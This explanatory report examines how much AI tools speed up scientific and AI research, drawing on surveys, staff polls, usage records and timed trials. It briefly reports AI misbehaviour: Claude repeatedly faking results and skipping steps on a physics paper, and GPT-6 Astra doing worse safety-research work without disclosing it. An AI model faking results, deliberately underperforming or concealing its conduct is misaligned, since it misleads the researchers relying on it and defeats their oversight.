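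Review time also limits how much a person gains from running many agents at once. Someone who can do four tasks by hand in a 40-hour week, and needs 4 hours to review each task done by an agent, can approve only ten a week, however many agents are running. People may therefore stay involved in most of their work even when agents could produce all of it.

AI can need many hours of supervision on a difficult task. In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, wrote a physics paper with Claude Opus 4.5, guiding it as he would a second-year graduate student. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Claude repeatedly faked results, skipped steps or failed to incorporate its own earlier work. Schwartz spent more than 50 hours on oversight. He would still have saved time if the paper would otherwise have taken months, but someone less expert might have accepted the faked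 results.

### How much checking scientists do

The best figures on checking come from scientists in general, and AI researchers may differ from them. The largest survey, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech ran it jointly. Respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research.

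About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. A backlog grows when new hypotheses arrive faster than scientists can test them, even if they are testing as many as before. The survey did not measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, but Mihai Codreanu, who co-led it, told Gamble that many seemed worth considering (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026).

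In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages of research over the past two years. Of those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If respondents counted the seven hours before subtracting checking time, someone who saved that much and spent a quarter of it checking would still gain about five hours. For most of these people, checking used up a real share of the time saved, but far from all of it.

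The scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be over-represented. The checking figures cover only people who saved time, so they leave out anyone whose checking took up all the time AI would otherwise have saved.

Anthropic (2025) interviewed 125 scientists from more than 50 disciplines to test Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses Claude to conduct written interviews. Each interview lasted 10 to 15 minutes. In 79% of the interviews, trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI. A mathematician said that, with the time spent verifying the output, the work took about as long as before. An information security researcher said that having to confirm every detail defeated the purpose of using an agent. A chemical engineer complained that the answers changed with the wording of the question.

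Most of the scientists used AI only for tasks such as reviewing literature, coding and writing, and 91% wanted more help from it than they were getting. They were recruited through crowdworking platforms and knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI. The interviews took place before most of the improvements of 2026, which may partly explain why the results differ from those of Codreanu and colleagues. The questions also differed. A person can name reliability as the main barrier to using AI more and still save several hours a week on tasks where they already trust it.

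Usage records help verify what people report in interviews and surveys. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. Scientists probably check more than this, since the chats don't show when they rerun code or look up a reference themselves.

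OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also surveyed 251 scientists for the study. About 45% said they had to spend time reviewing, verifying or correcting ChatGPT's answers, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026), an Arabic news report. Even so, respondents estimated that research coding would take about three times as long without AI.

### Who reviews AI research

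In many sciences, checking a prediction means doing a physical experiment. A biologist who wants to know whether a predicted protein works has to make it and test it in living cells. Machine-learning researchers can usually test an idea on a computer, so they don't have to wait for cells or chemical reactions. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields still depend on access to compute, good data, good benchmarks and people who can interpret the results.

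Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers about AI agents in science. They said agents have made it easy to produce ideas, but validating them is still slow in most fields. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist, expects scientists to begin the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on an agent that proposes hypotheses, said one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output. Finding that claim may take a scientist with deep expertise.

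Natarajan wants agents that can identify which of their answers are uncertain. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reports its confidence in each part of a prediction, so scientists can concentrate on the doubtful parts. An agent that reported its confidence reliably would cut review time even if it made just as many mistakes. Nobody has yet worked out how to get equally dependable confidence estimates for open-ended scientific reasoning.

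Mathematicians have the best tools for checking, because a program such as Lean can verify a formal proof automatically. Thang Luong, who led work on a proof-writing agent at Google DeepMind, still expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Even after a proof is verified, people have to work out what it means and which questions to pursue next. Alignment researchers will also have to interpret results and choose new questions, usually without a verified proof to start from.

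In AI safety, the senior people best able to review work are already scarce. MATS reports that juniors often accept badly designed AI-written code and build on it until someone has to rewrite it all. Giving every junior a team of agents may therefore create more work for an organisation's few senior people. For this reason, employers expected the ability to validate AI work to become more valuable.

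Reviewers cannot assume that every fault is an honest mistake, because OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing this.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many hours machine-learning or alignment researchers spend reviewing AI-written code and results. In its early 2026 survey, METR asked respondents what permissions they gave AI tools, how they reviewed the work, and whether an AI had taken a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence, but its report does not analyse the answers.

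## How much faster staff say AI makes them, and how far to believe it

Reviewing AI's work uses up part of the time AI saves, so the net gain is what matters to a research team. Anthropic and METR have tried to measure it mainly by asking people, while OpenAI has published records of what its agents do. At Anthropic, the typical answer rose from a 20% gain in August 2024 to a fourfold increase in output in March 2026. The few experiments that timed people at work produced much smaller figures.

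### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

On average, the 132 engineers and researchers in Anthropic's study said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and were 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and been 20% more productive. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

More than half used Claude daily for debugging, 42% to understand existing code, and 37% to build new features. Staff used it less for high-level design and planning, where they also reported the smallest gains. They tended to keep work that called for taste or knowledge of the organisation, and to give Claude work that was dull, self-contained or easy to check.

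For nearly every kind of task, respondents on balance reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or persisted with problems they would once have abandoned.

Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it. This included documentation, small tools and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. The team that runs the first and largest stage of Claude's training used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments.

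More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude, even though they used it for most of their work. They may have differed on whether work that still gets a light check counts as fully delegated.

Anthropic compared these answers with 200,000 Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. Over those six months, the longest run of actions Claude took in a session without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and the share of sessions involving design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. Staff were therefore delegating more, but the session records don't measure how long the work would have taken without Claude. Anthropic also found that engineers merged 67% more code changes per day after the company adopted Claude Code, which it considers roughly consistent with the 50% staff reported.

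The sample probably overrepresented people with strong opinions. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal chat channels and 64 by messaging 207 people directly. The answers were not anonymous, so some employees may have wanted to sound positive about their employer's product. Respondents also had to remember how productive they had been a year earlier.

### From 16 people to 130

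Anthropic releases each major model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Several of these cards include staff polls because Anthropic has to judge whether a model could replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Either would cross a risk threshold in the company's safety policy.

In early 2026, Anthropic polled 16 people on how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised productivity. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times the output. The figures appear in a LessWrong comment on Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about the model that followed. The poll was so small that removing the one 700% answer would lower the mean to about 115%.

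Anthropic relied mainly on its poll of 16 staff when it judged that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of entry-level researchers, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the poll provided little evidence about the risk from automated R&D, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

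A larger poll followed in March 2026, when Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

| Date | Respondents | Reported productivity or output, compared with working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 (recalled a year later) | 132 Anthropic staff | 1.2 times |
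| August 2025 | The same 132 | 1.5 times |
| Early 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | 2.5 times |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic staff | About 4 times |

The models improved greatly over this period, so some of the rise is surely real. But Anthropic changed the sample, the wording and the type of average between polls, and the table can't show how much of the rise came from those changes.

Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It had similar doubts about a separate survey of 18 people. One of them thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened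 with the previous model.

Staff also made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

### Why fourfold output does not mean fourfold progress

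In an essay, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "4×" meant. A natural reading is that Anthropic would do equally well without any AI tools if its technical staff did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay calls this serial labour acceleration. Its author thought a fourfold acceleration was very unlikely and guessed that the figure was about 1.55×.

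The same number implies a much smaller gain if staff mean something else by it. They might mean that last week's work would take four times as long to repeat without AI, but that work may include tasks they chose only because AI made them easy. Or they might mean that AI is worth as much as hiring three more people for every employee, but four people may achieve less than one person working four times as fast.

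Even a true fourfold serial acceleration would not make AI progress four times as fast, because experiments would still have to share the same processors. Redwood Research's estimate uses the same formula for labour and compute that Tadepalli later applied to Anthropic. It also assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. If L is the serial acceleration and experiment compute stays fixed:

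pace of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

For L = 4, research progress is about 2.15 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. The author is unsure of the exponent and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. With the author's own guess of 1.55 for L, overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast.

Anthropic had made a similar distinction in the Mythos Preview card. It estimated that the fourfold gain its staff reported raised the overall pace by less than a factor of two, because researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale. Anthropic thought doubling the pace would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40-fold, whereas by Redwood Research's formula a serial acceleration of about 5.3 would be enough.

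The gap matters because 5.3 is close to what staff were already reporting, while 40 is far above it. If the pace is proportional to staff output raised to some power, Anthropic's figure implies an exponent of about 0.19, which is within the range implied by Forethought's interviews. With that exponent, a fourfold gain in output would make the pace only 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic did not publish the model behind its estimate. Redwood Research suggested that it either publish the model or let an outside group review it privately.

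Two months after the card, Anthropic explained that it had asked respondents to compare their output on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude tasks people took up only because AI made them easy, though busy respondents may not have kept to it.

### What later system cards add

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 gave no new poll figure. The company wrote that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully but was well short of doubling the pace of progress. The gains were mostly in engineering execution rather than research judgement. This agrees with what staff had said about design and planning the previous August, but Anthropic has not published most of the internal measures behind the statement.

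The September card for Mythos 5.1 reached much the same conclusion about the pace. Anthropic also published an assessment by METR, which suspected that the fourfold gain staff reported in the poll was an overestimate. METR did not make its own estimate at that point, but it expected Mythos 5.1 to help researchers more than Mythos Preview had.

According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled rests on an estimate of 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3. The estimate concerns a newer internal model, so it doesn't contradict the earlier cards. If it refers to AI progress as a whole, then by Redwood Research's formula staff would have to be working almost five times as fast with the same compute. In that case, the fourfold answers staff gave in March may have been premature rather than absurd. But if Anthropic also added a lot of research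 compute, as Tadepalli argues, a much smaller gain per person would explain the estimate.

### What OpenAI measured

In its September 2026 account, OpenAI published records of activity but did not state how much faster AI made its research. It counted how long agents ran, and found that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The tenth who used the most were each using more than $7,000 a day. "Researcher" here includes managers and people who maintain infrastructure.

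Researchers were also writing more code, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of coding agents, but OpenAI had also acquired far more compute, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The count also doesn't measure whether the additional experiments were as useful as the earlier ones.

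OpenAI warned that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that the overall pace of progress will probably rise more slowly than the figures do. Researchers must design a new training method, test its effect, write code that works at scale and add the method safely to the main training run, and a problem at any step can delay the rest. OpenAI can already see its mix of work changing, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. The speedup formula rests on the same reasoning. OpenAI also says that compute is already a limit and may matter more as other limits ease.

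For security reasons, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model in August. Over the next week, the processors allocated to reinforcement-learning work on that class of model fell by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed processors. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for them, which is some evidence that experiments had been waiting for compute. But one week of data can't show how valuable the substitute experiments were.

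### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

In its February–April 2026 survey, METR tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value, which the company polls had mixed together. METR asked respondents to judge value by what they, their team or their managers would care about.

One of METR's examples shows how much speed uplift can exceed value uplift. A researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 hours plus 120, or 156 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report a speed uplift of 3.9. But if the website is worth only as much as 8 hours of the researcher's ordinary work, the week produced 44 hours' worth of work instead of 40, and the value uplift is 1.1.

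In a real case of this kind, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. The fixes may well have been worthwhile, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the four years should not be counted as time saved.

METR asked respondents in three ways how much AI changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce something as valuable as their last month's work. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their value they would have produced without AI. The medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed.

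METR had expected an even wider gap between speed and value. It also found that people's answers were inconsistent. Someone who says they would have needed two months without AI should also say they would have produced about half the value in one month, but the two answers differed noticeably. And because dividing work among several people takes time, respondents should have said they needed more copies of themselves than months, but METR found no clear sign of this.

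The median respondent put the value uplift at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The question was worded the same way for all three dates.

METR doubted several of the largest claims. It looked closely at seven respondents who had given at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could view public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. It doubted two others because their descriptions of what agents could do did not match its own impression. A fifth appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought that person had gained more in speed or quantity than in value. The other two had given too little information to judge.

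METR's own staff reported less value uplift than any other group it studied. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that they knew about its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them, and lowered their answers to compensate. They may also have lowered their answers too far, or their work may have suited AI less well. If the first explanation is right, respondents' answers depend partly on whether they know about this tendency to overestimate.

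Few of the people METR emailed replied, so those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Respondents who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. They may really have benefited more, or people who believe in the tools may use them more.

Estimates based on session records have the same problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. METR compared these estimates with the time people actually spent and found time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true gain was substantially lower. The analysis covered only tasks that people had chosen to do with Claude Code, so a website like the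 one described above would count for all the hours an engineer would have needed to build it.

### What happened when METR timed people

METR's best-known trial tested older AI tools. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet afterwards the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

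In other words, developers thought that a job that would take 100 minutes without AI had taken about 80 with it, when it had actually taken about 119. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error this large would eliminate the 50% gain that Anthropic's staff reported in August 2025 and reduce the fourfold gain they reported in March 2026 to about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect an error of the same size with different tools and tasks, but these figures show how much such an error could matter.

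Anthropic responded that AI did badly in METR's trial on the kinds of task that its own staff said they didn't delegate, such as work that relied on unwritten knowledge. Staff who choose well when to use AI could gain more than developers who used it on a random half of their tasks. This is a reasonable argument that AI speeds staff up, but it doesn't show that they can measure by how much. The trial's developers could also choose not to use AI on the tasks where METR allowed it.

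The first study's result no longer applies to the tools in use. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

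METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

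A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer leaves the last two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

The developers who took part did not always finish the tasks METR had told them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Those who ran agents in the background often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than it had measured, and could be much larger for the developers and tasks missing from its data.

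The trial therefore tended to lose the people who gained most from AI, while METR's survey may have attracted them. The true gain for a typical developer in early 2026 may lie between the two sets of figures, but nobody has run both a survey and a trial on the same group with recent tools. METR knows of only one study that has done both, its own trial of early 2025. Gains have generally been larger in surveys than in experiments, but most of the experiments are older and tested weaker AI.

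### Reports of speed and reports of bottlenecks

The trials are a reason to distrust exact speedup multipliers, but a weaker reason to distrust a researcher who names a bottleneck, because estimating a speedup and naming a bottleneck rely on memory in different ways.

To say how much faster AI made a task, a person has to estimate how long the task would have taken without it. The developers in the 2025 study were judging their own work and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A researcher who says that an experiment waited nine days for processors is describing an event, as were CSET's respondents when they said how often a lack of data had led them to reject a project. People can misremember events, but they can report them without estimating what would have happened otherwise.

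A team can also identify a bottleneck without knowing its size. If finished experiments are waiting for one reviewer, the team can see where the delay is without knowing whether AI made the coding two or four times as fast. But when two limits are close in size, misjudging either by 50% could make the smaller one look larger.

Other reports about limits have the same weakness as the speed estimates. Forethought's interviewees had to imagine a company with 900 times as much thinking, which is much further from their experience than doing one coding task without AI. People's estimates of how they divide their week are also unreliable. Many of METR's respondents gave percentages that added up to an impossible total.

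People who overestimate how much AI speeds them up can also misjudge what limits their work. Someone who believes that coding with AI takes almost no time will look for the bottleneck elsewhere, even while spending half the week repairing code. The developers in the first trial were in roughly this position, and few would have blamed the AI tools if asked what was slowing their projects down.

Respondents also have different incentives when answering the two kinds of question. Anthropic's employees may feel some pressure to praise Claude, while a researcher who wants more processors has a reason to say they are scarce. Nobody appears to have tested claims of scarcity experimentally, for example by giving randomly chosen teams more compute and seeing whether their projects finished sooner.

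### How to ask better questions

METR mainly advises AI companies to ask about value and define it carefully, because value is closer to what a person contributes to research. It would rather ask managers or people who study productivity than individual engineers. Managers decide what to spend on AI tools and may give less biased answers. But they see less of the time their staff lose to checking and repair, and some may want to justify the money already spent.

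Redwood Research's essay argues that the views of employees who have thought hard about what "uplift" means are worth more than an unbiased average of quick answers. METR criticised Anthropic's poll of 16 people and asks for larger samples. A company could do both by polling widely and then interviewing a smaller group at length. Anthropic found that estimates fell after discussion, which suggests that the interviews would change the result.

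Redwood Research also asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and would prefer an outside group to run the same survey at several companies. METR also wants to repeat its questions inside the major AI companies. For now, Anthropic's fourfold figure and METR's range of 1.4 to 2 come from different people answering different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much more Anthropic's staff actually gain. Anthropic has said future studies should collect answers anonymously.

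METR hopes to survey the same people again, and in March 2027 it could compare the value uplift they report then with their earlier forecast of 2.5 times. Respondents who expect to see their old answers again may also think harder about the new ones. If the forecast matches the later report, respondents will have been consistent, but both figures could still be wrong.

In METR's 2026 survey, the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate salaries and partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work. It also suggests putting the question to employers and actually taking away some respondents' AI access for a month, so that people name a price knowing they could lose access.
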